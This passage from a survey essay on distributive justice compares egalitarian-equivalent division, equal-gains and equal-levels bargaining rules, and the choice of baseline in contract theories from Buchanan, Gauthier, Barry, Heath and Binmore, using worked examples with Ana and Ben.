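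Where no such scale exists, Peitler proposes measuring each person's result against that person's own possibilities, with 0 for the disagreement point and 1 for the best available outcome. He argues that these relative numbers are comparable between people even though the original ones aren't. Ana and Ben could each gain at most 6 units without pushing the other below the baseline, so a gain of 3 counts as one half for both, and doubling Ana's numbers no longer has any effect. The solution Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 equalizes these relative gains, while Peitler's maximizes their sum.

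The weakness of this approach is that the best available outcome may matter enormously to one person and very little to another. Peitler and Schlag discuss an example from Pearce. Four kindergarten children would each have 1,001 toys under one option and 1,000 under another. A fifth child would die under the first option and recover from a life-threatening illness under the second. If we score each option 0 or 1 for each child, with 1 for the option that is better for that child, the first option wins by 4 to 1.

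Peitler and Schlag avoid this result with a version of their rule that sets the scale by every conceivable outcome, including those in which one of the other four children dies. On that scale, 1,000 toys are worth almost as much as 1,001, and the second option wins with nearly 5 points against 4. They also derive a version that sets the scale by the available options alone. If these two were the only options, the first would win and the fifth child would die. Relative scales therefore still require comparisons between people, because someone has to decide which outcomes count as equally good or bad for everyone. For the children, the sensible choice relies on the judgment that death is about as bad for one as for another.

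Other theorists avoid comparing welfare by measuring something else, as Rawls did with primary goods. Economists have constructed comparable levels from people's own preferences, by asking how much of a fixed bundle of goods each person would consider as good as her actual situation.

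## Equal levels measured against a reference bundle, 1978 to the present

In 1978 the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed a way to equalize levels without comparing one person's welfare with another's. They called a division of goods *egalitarian-equivalent* if there is one bundle that every person considers exactly as good as her own share, even if the shares are very different.

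Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 12 units of each of two goods. Ana values a unit of the first good twice as much as a unit of the second, and Ben values the second twice as much as the first. Suppose Ana takes all of the first good and Ben takes all of the second. To Ana, 8 units of the second good are worth 4 of the first, so she is indifferent between her share and 8 units of each good, or (8, 8). Ben is indifferent between his share and (8, 8) for the same reason. Both prefer their shares to equal division, which would give each of them (6, 6).

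The method uses only each person's choices between bundles, so doubling or squaring Ana's welfare numbers makes no difference, and nobody has to find out whether she enjoys her share more than Ben enjoys his. The method therefore equalizes a kind of welfare level without requiring level comparability.

### Finding the division

Pazner and Schmeidler's argument that such a division exists is also a procedure for finding one:

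1. Give Ana and Ben (6, 6) each. This is inefficient, since both would gain by trading.
2. Imagine that each of them had (7, 7). That would take 14 units of each good, which they don't have. But Ana would be just as well off with 10.5 units of the first good, and Ben with 10.5 of the second, and there are enough real goods for that.
3. Keep enlarging the imaginary bundle in the same proportions until no real division can match it. At (8, 8) Ana needs all 12 units of the first good and Ben all 12 of the second, so they must stop.

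The result is efficient, because otherwise the common level could have been higher. In *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016) note that the method requires only that preferences be continuous and that people prefer more to less.

Pazner and Schmeidler presented the idea as a fair arbitration scheme. An arbitrator can start from equal division and improve everyone's position equally, without judging whose happiness matters more. The result also satisfies maximin if we measure each share by the fraction of the total stock that its owner would accept in exchange. Ana and Ben both have two thirds by this measure, and any other division would leave one of them with less. Their gains are also equal, since both start at (6, 6) and rise to the equivalent of (8, 8).

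Bogomolnaia and Moulin state that, for two people, this rule is the same as *Adjusted Winner*, a procedure divorcing couples can use to split their assets. Each person divides 100 points among the goods. Ana would put about 67 points on the first good and 33 on the second, and she and Ben would each receive goods worth about 67 of their own points.

### Changing the reference

So far the imaginary bundle has contained the two goods in the same proportion as the total stock. The definition doesn't require this. Other reference bundles lead to other divisions, all of them efficient and egalitarian-equivalent:

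| What the reference contains | Ana's share | Ben's share | Common bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods equally | (12, 0) | (0, 12) | (8, 8) |
| Four units of the first good for each unit of the second | (12, 3) | (0, 9) | (12, 3) |
| Only the first good | (12, 4.8) | (0, 7.2) | (14.4, 0) |
| Only the second good | (7.2, 0) | (4.8, 12) | (0, 14.4) |

If the reference contains only the first good, Ben ends with 7.2 units of the second. He would prefer equal division, which is worth 9 units of the second good to him. He does badly because he cares little for the reference good. He would need two units of it to replace each unit he has, so his 7.2 units count as 14.4 and he is counted as well off. Ana's 4.8 units of the second good count as only 2.4.

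Choosing a reference is therefore like choosing a baseline. Someone has to do it before applying the rule, and the rule doesn't specify how. Here, the choice can leave Ben with 40 percent less than he would otherwise get.

But baselines can differ from person to person. If Ben had fenced off most of both goods before the arbitrator arrived, his baseline would be higher, and the equal-gains rule would give him more. The reference bundle would still be the same for him and Ana. A shared reference also can't favour one of two people with the same preferences. If each finds their own share exactly as good as the same bundle, both must find the two shares equally good. Unequal baselines can leave two such people at very different levels of welfare. For this reason, a badly chosen reference seems less unjust than an unequal baseline, although it still disfavours Ben's tastes.

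A good argument for using the proportions of the total stock is that the procedure then starts at equal division and only moves up, so nobody can end up worse off than with an equal share of everything. In effect, this guarantee protects the same baseline for everyone. The survey *Fair Allocation Rules* calls the guarantee the equal-division lower bound. It avoids the term "individually rational" because that would imply that people are entitled to equal division, which may not be true.

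### Envy

Economists already had another test of fairness, called *no-envy*, which requires that nobody prefer someone else's share to her own. Despite its name, the test concerns only preferences between bundles, not feelings. When the reference bundle is proportional to the stock, Ana and Ben's division passes the test, but a division among three people can fail it.

Suppose Eva, Finn and Grace share 9 units of each of two goods. Eva values the first good twice as much as the second, Finn wants only the second, and Grace values both equally. Under the egalitarian-equivalent division, each person is indifferent between their share and a bundle of 4 units of each good. An alternative is to give everyone the same budget and let them buy what they like at market prices, which are equal for the two goods in this example.

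| Division | Eva | Finn | Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian-equivalent | (6, 0) | (0, 4) | (3, 5) |
| Market with equal budgets | (6, 0) | (0, 6) | (3, 3) |

In the first row, Grace has more of both goods than Finn, and he would swap shares with her. A defender of that division can correctly reply that 4 units of the second good do as much for Finn as (4, 4) would, while Grace needs 8 units in all to reach the same point. But it is hard to see why Finn should accept less of both goods for that reason. In the second row, nobody envies anyone else, because each person could have bought any of the others' shares.

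The market division also has a weakness, which is that it leaves Grace no better off than equal division would. Eva and Finn get all the benefit of exchange, even though Grace's willingness to take either good helps make the exchange possible. Bogomolnaia and Moulin concede this in a similar example, but they think egalitarian equivalence overcompensates the flexible person. In their example, which has four people, that person gets half of every good.

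No-envy can also be incompatible with efficiency when people differ in how productive they are, as *Fair Allocation Rules* explains. Pazner and Schmeidler's approach still works in such cases, and economists have used it to design transfers between people with unequal talents.

### When extra goods make someone worse off

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an advantage of egalitarian equivalence is that it fits principles of solidarity, under which an improvement in resources or technology should benefit everyone, while no-envy conflicts with them. But whether egalitarian equivalence respects these principles depends on the reference bundle. It does if the bundle is fixed in advance, because extra goods can then only raise the level that everyone can reach, but it may not if the bundle is the total stock of goods, because extra goods then also change the measure.

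Bogomolnaia and Moulin give an example with three people and one unit each of three goods. Each person values a different good at 3 and the other two at 1, so each takes her favourite and has three fifths of the value of the whole stock. Suppose a fourth good is added, which the first person doesn't want and the other two value at 4. If those two split it, each has 5 out of a possible 9, which is less than three fifths. To equalize the fractions, the rule transfers about 7 percent of the first person's good to the other two. The first person therefore loses from the addition of a good she doesn't want, even though the other two were already better off before the transfer.

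A fixed reference would protect her, but it might leave someone below equal division, as the first-good reference left Ben. In general, no efficient rule can provide both protections. But Bogomolnaia and Moulin show that the market rule does so when the values of different goods add up, as they do in all these examples. This is a strong argument for the market rule in such cases.

They also find that egalitarian equivalence rewards people for exaggerating their interest in goods they don't receive. If Ana claimed that the second good was worth three quarters as much to her as the first, instead of half, Ben would have to give her about one unit of it. The comparison with the market rule reverses when people need goods in fixed proportions, as users of cloud computing may need memory and processing power. Both rules then avoid envy, but only egalitarian equivalence gives nobody a reason to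 lie.

### Deriving the reference from axioms

Marc Fleurbaey and the economist François Maniquet have done most to answer the complaint that the reference is arbitrary. They study rankings of all possible divisions, which governments need because taxes and other policies rarely achieve the best division. Pazner and Schmeidler had already mentioned that their idea yields such a ranking, and Pazner set it out more fully in 1979. In *Fair social orderings* (2007), Fleurbaey and Maniquet characterized two families of such rankings using conditions of equity and robustness.

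Pazner's ranking measures each share by the fraction of the total stock that its owner would accept in exchange, and prefers the division whose lowest fraction is higher. Fleurbaey (2004), in *Two Criteria for Social Decisions*, derived it from five conditions:

- *Weak Pareto*: a division is better if everyone prefers it.
- *Transfer*: if two people have the same preferences and one has more of every good, moving goods from her to the other doesn't make things worse, provided that she still has more afterwards.
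- *Independence of other curves*: the ranking of two divisions depends only on the indifference curves through the bundles people hold in them. (A person's indifference curve contains all the bundles she considers equally good.)
- *Scale independence*: rescaling all bundles and preferences together changes nothing.
- *Preference for equal division*: equal division of the whole stock is at least as good as any division with a smaller average of every good, if someone in that division has less of every good than the average and no more of any good than anyone else.

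Any ranking that meets all five must agree with Pazner's whenever his ranks one division strictly above another.

The last condition excludes references like the one that hurt Ben. Suppose equal division of 12 units of each good is replaced by a wasteful division that gives Ana (7, 7) and Ben (4, 4). Measured in the first good alone, Ana's share rises from 9 to 10.5 and Ben's falls from 18 to 12. Because the lowest figure has risen from 9 to 10.5, a ranking based on the first good places the wasteful division above equal division, even though it gives Ben a third less of everything and throws away a unit of each good. That is a good reason to reject this reference, but it will convince only people who accept equal division as the natural starting point.

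Together, the other four conditions require absolute priority for the worse-off of two people with the same preferences. This looks too strong to follow from them, because the transfer condition applies only to even transfers. Fleurbaey and Maniquet call a similar result surprising in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* (2011).

To see how it arises, suppose a reform would make a rich person much worse off and a poor person slightly better off. The ranking is allowed to depend only on the curves through the bundles they hold before and after the reform, so we can draw the rich person's other curves as we like. We draw one that runs just below her old curve in the region where bundles contain mostly the first good, and just above her new curve in the region where they contain mostly the second. She can then move from the old level to the new one by giving up a small amount of goods in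 the first region and another small amount in the second. Two small, even transfers to the poor person therefore account for her whole loss, however large it is.

One could escape this conclusion by rejecting the condition about curves. But Fleurbaey and Maniquet also derive absolute priority without it, as Matthew Adler explains in his review of their book, *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*. They instead require the ranking to ignore people whom a change doesn't affect, and they strengthen the transfer condition to cover people with different preferences whose curves don't cross. Adler finds the requirement to ignore unaffected people harder to contest.

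The main rival, a ranking that Fleurbaey and Maniquet introduced, values people's shares as if they could first trade them at imaginary market prices. Suppose the only options are equal division and a division that gives Ana (12, 4) and Ben (0, 8). The second is efficient but worse for Ben. Measured in fractions of the stock, the lowest value is 50 percent under equal division and 44 percent under the efficient division, so equal division ranks higher. On the market measure, the lowest value is 37.5 percent under equal division and about 42 percent under the efficient division, so the efficient division ranks higher. But with only these two options, Ana and Ben can't make the trades that the market measure is based on, so an egalitarian has reason to prefer equal division.

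### Should the ranking depend on the stock?

Adler objects that this ranking of divisions depends on the total stock of goods. Normally we decide what is better and then choose the best option available, without letting the limits on what we can do shape our goals.

Ana and Ben's case shows how odd the dependence can be. With 12 units of each good, giving each person all of his or her favourite good ranks above giving Ana (12, 4.8) and Ben (0, 7.2). Now suppose someone discovers another 108 units of the first good that nobody can reach, which raises the stock to (120, 12). The lowest fraction under the first division is now Ana's, because her 12 units are worth only 9.5 percent of the stock to her. Under the second division, the lowest is Ben's 10 percent. The ranking reverses, although each division still gives both people the same goods as before.

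Fleurbaey and Maniquet could avoid this by fixing the reference once and for all. They discuss such a ranking but don't endorse it. They reply that a ranking that ignores the stock and respects unanimous preferences may fail to select equal division even when equal division is efficient. Adler doesn't think this would necessarily be a fault, since people with equal bundles and different preferences may not be equally well off. He prefers to rank divisions by a comparable measure of well-being, which would also allow a more moderate priority for the worse-off. But he concedes that economists and philosophers have not agreed on how to construct that measure.

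How much the lack of such a measure matters depends on what the bundles include. If they include only income, the reference method gives Carla and Dev 10 units each, even if Dev spends two thirds of his income on care for a disability. Adler notes that Fleurbaey and Maniquet also consider bundles that include things nobody can transfer. Suppose the bundles include health, and both people agree that the disability is as bad as losing two thirds of one's income. Dev then gets 15 units and Carla 5, whatever state of health the reference specifies, because their preferences are the same. If Dev has expensive tastes instead of a disability, he still gets 10. The reference method can therefore distinguish the two cases, which maximin over welfare and maximin over income both treated alike.

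## Which baseline is fair? Mutual advantage and impartiality, 1974 to the present

Anyone who wants to equalize gains must say what each person's baseline should be, whereas a single reference bundle can serve a whole group. Social contract theorists face a similar question because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every such theory describes an initial situation and the people who make an agreement in it. Rawls had complained that Braithwaite's analysis lacked a morally acceptable status quo, and philosophers and economists have since defended several candidates for one.

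### Five baselines for Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben are neighbouring farmers. Years ago Ben fenced off the well they both used, and he now forces Ana to work in his fields for part of each week. She has 2 units of welfare and he has 12. If they cooperated freely, they would have 20 units to share. What each of them would have without an agreement depends on what we imagine happening instead:

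- *Status quo*: the present arrangements continue.
- *Threats*: each harms the other. Ben destroys part of Ana's crop and she damages his fences.
- *No interaction*: they leave each other alone but keep what they now hold. Ana stops working for Ben but still can't use the well.
- *Corrected holdings*: they leave each other alone and the well is open again. Ben has a unit more than he would with the fence, because he no longer has to guard it.
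- *Equal division*: each starts with half of the 20 units.

| Baseline | Ana and Ben at the baseline | Gain for each | Equal-gains outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (2, 12) | 3 | (5, 15) |
| Threats | (0, 11) | 4.5 | (4.5, 15.5) |
| No interaction | (3, 7) | 5 | (8, 12) |
| Corrected holdings | (6, 8) | 3 | (9, 11) |
| Equal division | (10, 10) | 0 | (10, 10) |

The rule and the total are the same in every row, but Ana's result ranges from 4.5 to 10. She does worst under threats because she would lose 2 units in a fight and Ben would lose only 1. The no-interaction outcome happens to match the earlier maximin answer with voluntary participation, but here Ben reaches 12 by gaining 5 units over a baseline of 7, whereas under maximin he gained nothing over 12.

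Otsuka notes that Rawls uses equal division as the benchmark for income and wealth in his argument from reciprocity. Anyone who accepts equal division as the baseline for welfare can apply the equal-levels rule directly, without considering gains.

### Starting from existing rights

The economist James Buchanan made the best-known case for using the status quo as the baseline. "We start from here", he writes in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of his 1975 book *The Limits of Liberty*. He argues that any reform has to begin with the rights people have now, because no others exist for a state to enforce. He denies that this is a defence of existing arrangements, since almost everyone would prefer something different.

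Buchanan looks beneath existing rights to what people would have in anarchy, after subtracting what they use up in attack and defence. He calls this the natural distribution, and as Econlib explains, it is the point from which people could negotiate their first constitution. In his example, A would have 10 units in anarchy and B would have 2. They agree to disarm and move to 15 and 7, so each gains 5. Much later, A comes to believe that each would now get 6 in anarchy. A may then accept a change to 13 and 9, because B might otherwise stop respecting A's claim to 15.

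The first agreement in this story gives equal gains, but the second doesn't. From a baseline of 6 each, equal gains would give both people 11, but A gives up only as much as he thinks he must to keep the rest safe. Buchanan is explaining when a person with more would agree to have less, and he deliberately leaves justice out of the explanation. He suspects that some wealthy people who argue for redistribution in the name of justice are protecting property they couldn't keep in a real struggle. He expects this more from owners of inherited property than from people who live by their talents, since talents are harder to take away.

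We can observe the status quo, unlike the other baselines, and it shows which reforms everyone could accept today. But using it as the standard of fairness is unfair to Ana. To escape forced labour and reach (5, 15), she has to let Ben keep all 12 units that he gets partly by coercing her, and also give him half of the benefit of stopping.

### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) rejects this baseline. Gauthier wanted to show that people who care only about their own interests would still have reason to accept moral constraints. As Koons (1994) explains in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, Gauthier argues that people who pursue their own interests without constraint end up worse off than they need to be. They do better if they become disposed to keep agreements, even when breaking one would benefit them, because others have a reasonable chance of recognizing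 this disposition and cooperate only with people who have it.

These people still have to divide what they gain by cooperating. In Gauthier's account each begins by claiming the most she could get without pushing anyone else below the baseline. Since not everyone can have their full claim, they then make concessions. If $m_i$ is a person's claim, her *relative concession* is

$$\frac{m_i - u_i}{m_i - d_i}$$

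A bargainer's relative concession is 0 if she gets everything she claimed and 1 if she gets only her baseline. Gauthier argues that rational bargainers will make the largest relative concession as small as possible, a principle he called *minimax relative concession*. This also makes the smallest relative gain as large as possible, because a person who concedes two fifths of her possible gain receives the other three fifths. David Braybrooke describes the two formulations as mirror images in *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (1982). According to Moehler's *Orthodox rational choice contractarianism* (2016), Gauthier later preferred the name *maximin proportionate gain*.

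For two people, Gauthier's principle is the solution that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. It agrees with the equal-gains rule when both people have the same maximum gain. From corrected holdings of (6, 8), Ana can claim 12 and Ben can claim 14, a gain of 6 each. Each concedes half of that gain, which gives (9, 11). The rules differ when one person could gain much more than the other. In the earlier case where Eva could get up to 10 units and Finn only up to 2, Gauthier's principle gives her 5 and him 1.

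Gauthier knew that this procedure would pass on any injustice in the baseline. Fair procedures, he wrote, "yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position" (quoted in Lehning, *Right Constraints?*). His baseline therefore excludes whatever people gain by making others worse off, a condition he called the *Lockean proviso*. The name refers to John Locke's requirement that people who take land leave "enough, and as good" for others, which Robert Nozick had reinterpreted in 1974. To apply the proviso, we ask how Ana would have fared without Ben. She would have had the well and her whole week to herself. Ben may not count what he gained from taking them, so the baseline is (6, 8). But if Ben's soil is simply better than Ana's, the proviso lets him keep that advantage, which accounts for his remaining lead of 2 units.

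### Would rational people accept the proviso?

Ben gets 11 units under the proviso and would get more if the baseline were the status quo, threats or no interaction, so Gauthier has to give him a reason to accept the proviso. One reason he gives is stability. He imagines masters who free their slaves in return for continued service, which spares the masters the effort of coercion and leaves both sides better off. Once the coercion has stopped, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving. This argument is convincing if the masters can't go back to coercion. But if Ben can rebuild his fence, Ana may have reason to keep to (5, 15).

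Koons considers an argument about incentives. Suppose a society measures gains from what people could take by force. If two people both stay unarmed, each gets 3. If only one arms, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both arm, each gets 2. Both will therefore arm, although both would prefer that neither did. Under the proviso, weapons don't improve anyone's baseline, so neither person arms and each gets 3.

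Koons replies that a society could also avoid the waste by setting the baseline at what people would get in an imaginary fight using only their natural strength, without any weapons they have acquired. Nobody would then gain by arming, but the strong would still start ahead. The argument from waste therefore shows only that a baseline shouldn't reward people for preparing to fight, and Gauthier also needs to show that it shouldn't favor the strong.

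Gauthier thinks rational people will refuse unfair terms, but Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman objected that each person would rather accept unfair deals when they are profitable and let others discourage such deals. Koons's remedy is to refuse to deal with anyone who accepts unfair terms, as well as with those who offer them. If enough people do this, everyone else does better by joining them. But this would work for almost any shared standard of fairness, including one with a bad baseline. Koons concludes that choosing a standard is a coordination problem, which precedent will often settle, however arbitrary the precedent.

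Groups can also improve their baselines without coercing anyone beforehand. In another of Koons's examples, three people must choose between (2, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 1.5). Given the other options he describes, Gauthier's principle selects (2, 2, 2) if they bargain separately, but (3, 3, 1.5) if the first two commit to bargaining as a bloc, because those two can already get something by cooperating without the third.

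Gauthier later stopped trying to derive the principle from the standard theory of rational choice. *Rational Deliberation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes him as calling that theory "mistaken" and proposing one based on cooperation and Pareto optimality instead. Moehler agrees that the standard theory can't justify maximin proportionate gain. Gauthier's change makes the proviso easier to defend, because it no longer has to serve everyone's interests. But it weakens his answer to the people he set out to persuade, who ask why they should accept moral constraints at all.

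### Barry's two theories of justice

In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry distinguished justice as mutual advantage, whose terms self-interested people would accept as better than no agreement, from justice as impartiality, whose terms people could accept after setting their bargaining power aside. He found elements of both in Rawls. Barry argued that terms based on mutual advantage must reflect unequal power, because if people behave justly out of self-interest, anyone whose share is small compared with his power has a reason to upset the agreement.

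Heath (2006), in *On the Scope of Egalitarian Justice*, answers with an example about a bank account. One person has $100 and another has $900, both earning no interest. An account that pays 5 percent requires a deposit of $1,000. If they pool their money, they earn $50 a year. Barry's argument suggests that the richer person will demand $45 and threaten to withdraw. Heath points out that the poorer person can make the same demand and the same threat, since neither can earn anything alone. An equal split of $25 each is therefore compatible with mutual advantage.

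Heath is right about the $50, provided that no other investors are available. (With many people looking to invest $100, the person with $900 could choose whoever asked for least.) But the two still end the year with $125 and $925, so the $800 gap remains. Heath replies that the gap may matter less as cooperation grows. If the two leave the interest in the account and divide it equally, they have about $590 and $1,390 after 14 years, so the richer person has a little over twice as much instead of nine times. Dividing the interest in proportion to the deposits would have kept the ratio at nine to one. Someone who cares about levels can welcome the smaller ratio and still ask why the $800 should be left out of the division.

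Gauthier answers that people don't owe equality to others merely because those others exist. He imagines sixteen castaways on separate islands, who differ in supplies, energy, cleverness and strength. Ocean currents let them send each other goods but not trade. Gauthier thinks the better-off castaways have no duty of justice to equalize. Heath finds the intuition clearer in his own case, in which we make radio contact with a planet like ours that has half our resources. He doubts that we would owe its inhabitants a quarter of everything we have, when the shipment would take generations and they could send nothing back.

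Many people will agree about the planet, but the example concerns strangers who can never cooperate with us. It doesn't show that two people who cooperate and live under the same laws should preserve the lead one of them would have had in isolation.

Even if people should keep the lead they would have without cooperation, that lead may be small. Heath argues that Gauthier counts too much of what people own as theirs before any cooperation. Property and markets depend on millions of people not stealing or cheating, which is a form of cooperation. A gifted specialist can specialize only because others grow her food. If isolation means having none of this, hardly anyone would have much. Suppose Ana and Ben would have 3 and 7 with no interaction but could have 100 together. Equal gains would then give them 48 and 52, which is close to equality. An advocate of equal gains who counts most social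 benefits as products of cooperation will therefore often agree in practice with an advocate of equal levels.

### People with nothing to offer

The castaways and the investors can all manage alone or contribute something. Critics of mutual advantage point to people who can do neither, such as infants and people with very severe disabilities. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit doesn't extend to animals, the unborn, or people born with disabilities that prevent them from contributing.

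Suppose Iris has a baseline of 0 and adds nothing to the 20 units that Ana and Ben can produce. Starting from corrected holdings, equal gains for all three would give Ana 8, Ben 10 and Iris 2. The shares don't depend on who produced what, so once Iris is in the group, her gain counts the same as anyone else's. But Ana and Ben would have 9 and 11 without her, so if people form a group only for their own advantage, they have no reason to let her in. Koons's limit on claims would also leave Iris with nothing, because nobody may claim so much that the others do worse than they would without her.

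Heath has two replies, both of which rely on counting respect for property as cooperation. The first concerns people who inherit nothing when others already own everything. If they can't find work, they may be worse off than if nobody owned anything, so their participation is voluntary only if they receive support. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on whether they could cause trouble.

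Heath's other reply does depend on that. Poor people who don't steal are refraining from harming others, and he thinks they should get credit for it. This brings back the threat advantage that Rawls objected to. In the table, Ana got less under the threat baseline than under any other, because she was the weaker fighter. If she could do enough damage to bring Ben down to 5, equal gains from (0, 5) would give her 7.5. Her share would then depend on how much harm she could do, and Iris, who can't harm anyone, would still get nothing.

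The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf offers a different defence of mutual advantage in *Strategic Justice* (2019). He denies that it has to restrict benefits to people who contribute. A convention can benefit everyone who supports it and still require them to help people who can't contribute.

A simple repeated version of Ana and Ben's situation shows how this could work. Suppose cooperation gives each of them a gain of 3 units a year, and a convention requires each to give 1 unit to Iris. Anyone who refuses loses the other's cooperation from then on. Keeping the convention is worth 2 units a year, while breaking it is worth 3 units once. If the chance that the arrangement continues from one year to the next is $p$, keeping it is at least as good when

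$$\frac{2}{1-p} \ge 3$$

which holds whenever $p$ is at least one third. Both then have a self-interested reason to help Iris, although she will never do anything for them.

This answers the claim that mutual advantage must exclude the vulnerable. But a convention of giving Iris nothing is also stable, and under it Ana and Ben would each have 3 units a year instead of 2. They have a self-interested reason to keep the generous convention if they already have it, but none to introduce it. If justice requires helping Iris, the requirement seems to come from concern for her or from an impartial principle that covers her.

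### What the welfare numbers leave out

The pair (2, 12) leaves out the fence and the forced labour. The economist John Roemer criticized bargaining theory in general for this kind of omission in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986). Bargaining theory reduces a problem to welfare numbers, and so discards facts about resources and rights that matter to justice. His later book, *Theories of distributive justice*, makes the related criticism that bargaining theory ignores which resources are available and how people rank them.

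Roemer also examined rules that take account of the resources being divided, though still without specifying what they are. He proved that any such rule meeting several apparently reasonable conditions must equalize welfare. This at first seems a striking argument for equal levels of welfare, because some of the conditions were meant to express equality of resources.

Scanlon (1986), in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, replied to the theorem while agreeing with the attack on bargaining theory. He mainly criticized a condition that Roemer motivates with the story of Andrea and Bob. Bob gets less welfare from corn than Andrea does because of a difference in their endorphins, chemicals that affect how people feel. Endorphins seem to be a hidden resource, so a fair division of corn should take them into account. Roemer's condition requires consistency between the problem that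 lists the hidden resource and the problem that doesn't.

Scanlon objects that the condition applies far beyond this story. It requires the same division of the remaining goods whenever two problems have the same welfare consequences, even if the goods are different and nothing is hidden. The natural reason to require this is a belief that only welfare matters. A supporter of equal resources rejects that belief, and so can accept the theorem without accepting equal levels of welfare.

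Scanlon also explains how to measure people's shares without adding up welfare. People who disagree about religion can still recognize a common interest in being free to practise one. A fair society protects that freedom for everyone, but it doesn't compensate a believer whose faith makes her feel guilty. Roemer had concluded that principles of justice must refer to specific goods, and Scanlon thinks arguments about justice refer to specific goods and interests at every stage.

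A bargaining theorist could respond by adjusting the baseline to reflect the missing facts, as moving it from (3, 7) to (6, 8) does for the well. The rule then uses welfare numbers that somebody has already corrected for past wrongs.

### Does the bargaining rule still add anything?

Correcting the baseline invites a regress. If we need a theory of justice to find the right baseline, that theory may already settle most of what the bargain was meant to settle. Gauthier partly concedes this. Lehning explains that Gauthier takes rights as the starting point for agreement, whereas Buchanan derives them from a contract. In *Bargaining for Justice*, Russell Hardin accordingly calls Gauthier's theory a partial theory of distributive justice, since it covers only what people gain by cooperating.

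How serious the regress is depends on how large those gains are. With 20 units and corrected holdings of (6, 8), voluntary participation limits Ana to between 6 and 12, and the rule only determines where in that range she ends up. With 100 units she could get anything from 6 to 92, so the choice of rule matters much more. Disagreement about the baseline matters much less, because the five baselines, with equal division now at 50 each, all give Ana between 44.5 and 50 under equal gains.

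Whether the regress objection succeeds also depends on why the baseline is just. Suppose (6, 8) is fair because each farmer is entitled to what he or she can produce without taking from the other. This principle doesn't determine who should get the 6 extra units they produce together, so a bargaining rule could be used to divide them. Now suppose that a baseline is fair only if it leaves people equally well off. We could apply that principle directly to the final outcome, so we wouldn't need to divide gains. The regress objection therefore defeats the use of equal gains to support equality of levels, but it doesn't work against someone who believes in prior entitlements and wants a rule for dividing what remains.

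Ken Binmore tries to avoid the regress by not asking for a just baseline. In *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (1994 and 1998) and *Natural Justice* (2005), he treats fairness as a habit that evolved because groups need some way to choose among many stable arrangements. People imagine that they might end up in anyone's position, which Binmore sees as an everyday version of Rawls's original position. No outside authority enforces what they choose.

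Suppose both baselines are 0 and the options are (1, 9) and (4, 4). Someone who is equally likely to be either person expects 5 units of welfare from the first option and 4 from the second. If an authority could bind people to their choice, they would choose (1, 9), as utilitarians such as John Harsanyi recommend. Without such an authority, whoever gets 1 unit can demand that they draw positions again, which would give her 5 on average. At (4, 4), neither person would gain from a new draw. Binmore concludes that agreements without outside enforcement have to be egalitarian, if people share some way of comparing their welfare.

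When the baselines are unequal, the argument also needs the premise that both people count from the status quo. A person in Ana's position at (5, 15) would also want a new draw if she compared her 5 with Ben's 15. She has no complaint only if they compare gains from the status quo, since each has gained 3. Binmore counts from the status quo because reform has to begin with society as it is. Buchanan gave the same reason, which explains where the negotiation starts but doesn't show that the starting point is fair.

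In Binmore's theory, a society can also give different weights to different people's gains. He argues that if people apply a fairness norm to the same problem for long enough, these weights adjust until the result matches that of Nash's rule. For Ana and Ben that is again (5, 15), so Ben keeps everything he had gained from the fence and from her forced labour.

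## Does voluntary participation favour equal gains? 1985 to the present

Another argument for equal gains doesn't try to show that the baseline is fair. It starts from what people will agree to:

1. If an agreement leaves someone below her baseline, she will refuse it unless somebody forces her to accept.
2. The equal-levels rule can leave people below their baselines, and the equal-gains rule can't.
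3. So egalitarians who can't use force, or who think it wrong, should equalize gains.

Ben would refuse (10, 10), for example, and Ana would be left with her baseline of 2. He would accept (5, 15).

The conclusion doesn't follow, because other rules also leave no one below their baseline. Maximin with voluntary participation gives (8, 12), where Ben loses nothing. Every full division that gives Ana between 2 and 8 units leaves both people at or above their baselines. The argument rules out (10, 10), but it needs a further premise to favour (5, 15) over (8, 12).

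### Giving to the worst-off first

Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter (2020), in *Constrained welfare egalitarianism in surplus-sharing problems*, work out the rival rule for any number of people who share a surplus of money. The surplus goes first to whoever has least, until she catches up with the next person. The two then share what comes next until they catch up with a third, and so on until the money runs out. Each person ends with

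$$u_i = \max(d_i, \lambda)$$

where the common level $\lambda$ is as high as the surplus allows. In their example, four people start with 0, 1, 3 and 8 units and have 8 more to share.

| Rule | Final amounts |
|---|---|
| Equal gains | 2, 3, 5, 10 |
| Worst-off first | 4, 4, 4, 8 |
| Equal levels | 5, 5, 5, 5 |

Equalising levels would take 3 units from the richest person, so she would do better to stay out. Under the worst-off-first rule, she neither gains nor loses. Calleja and colleagues prove that this rule gives the most equal final distribution of any that hands out the whole surplus without taking from anyone. The poorest person has at least as much as under any alternative, and so do the poorest two together, the poorest three together, and so on.

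They also show that only this rule meets four conditions:

- It hands out the whole surplus.
- It takes nothing from anyone.
- Dividing the surplus in stages gives the same result as dividing it all at once.
- If one person is ahead of another by at least the whole surplus, she gets none of it. They call this condition *less first*.

Equal gains also meet the first three conditions, so someone who accepts the second, voluntary participation, must still decide whether to accept less first. Ben is 10 units ahead and the surplus is 6, so less first gives all of it to Ana. A defender of equal gains will reject that division, but not because it makes Ben worse off.

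### Should Ben gain something?

At (8, 12) Ben has no reason to refuse or to agree. We could strengthen voluntary participation to require that everyone end up better off than at the baseline. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a rule of this kind. According to Virginia Tech's *PPE Research Moehler Publishes on the Nash Bargaining Solution* (2015), his rule selects the most egalitarian efficient outcome that improves on the state of nature for everyone.

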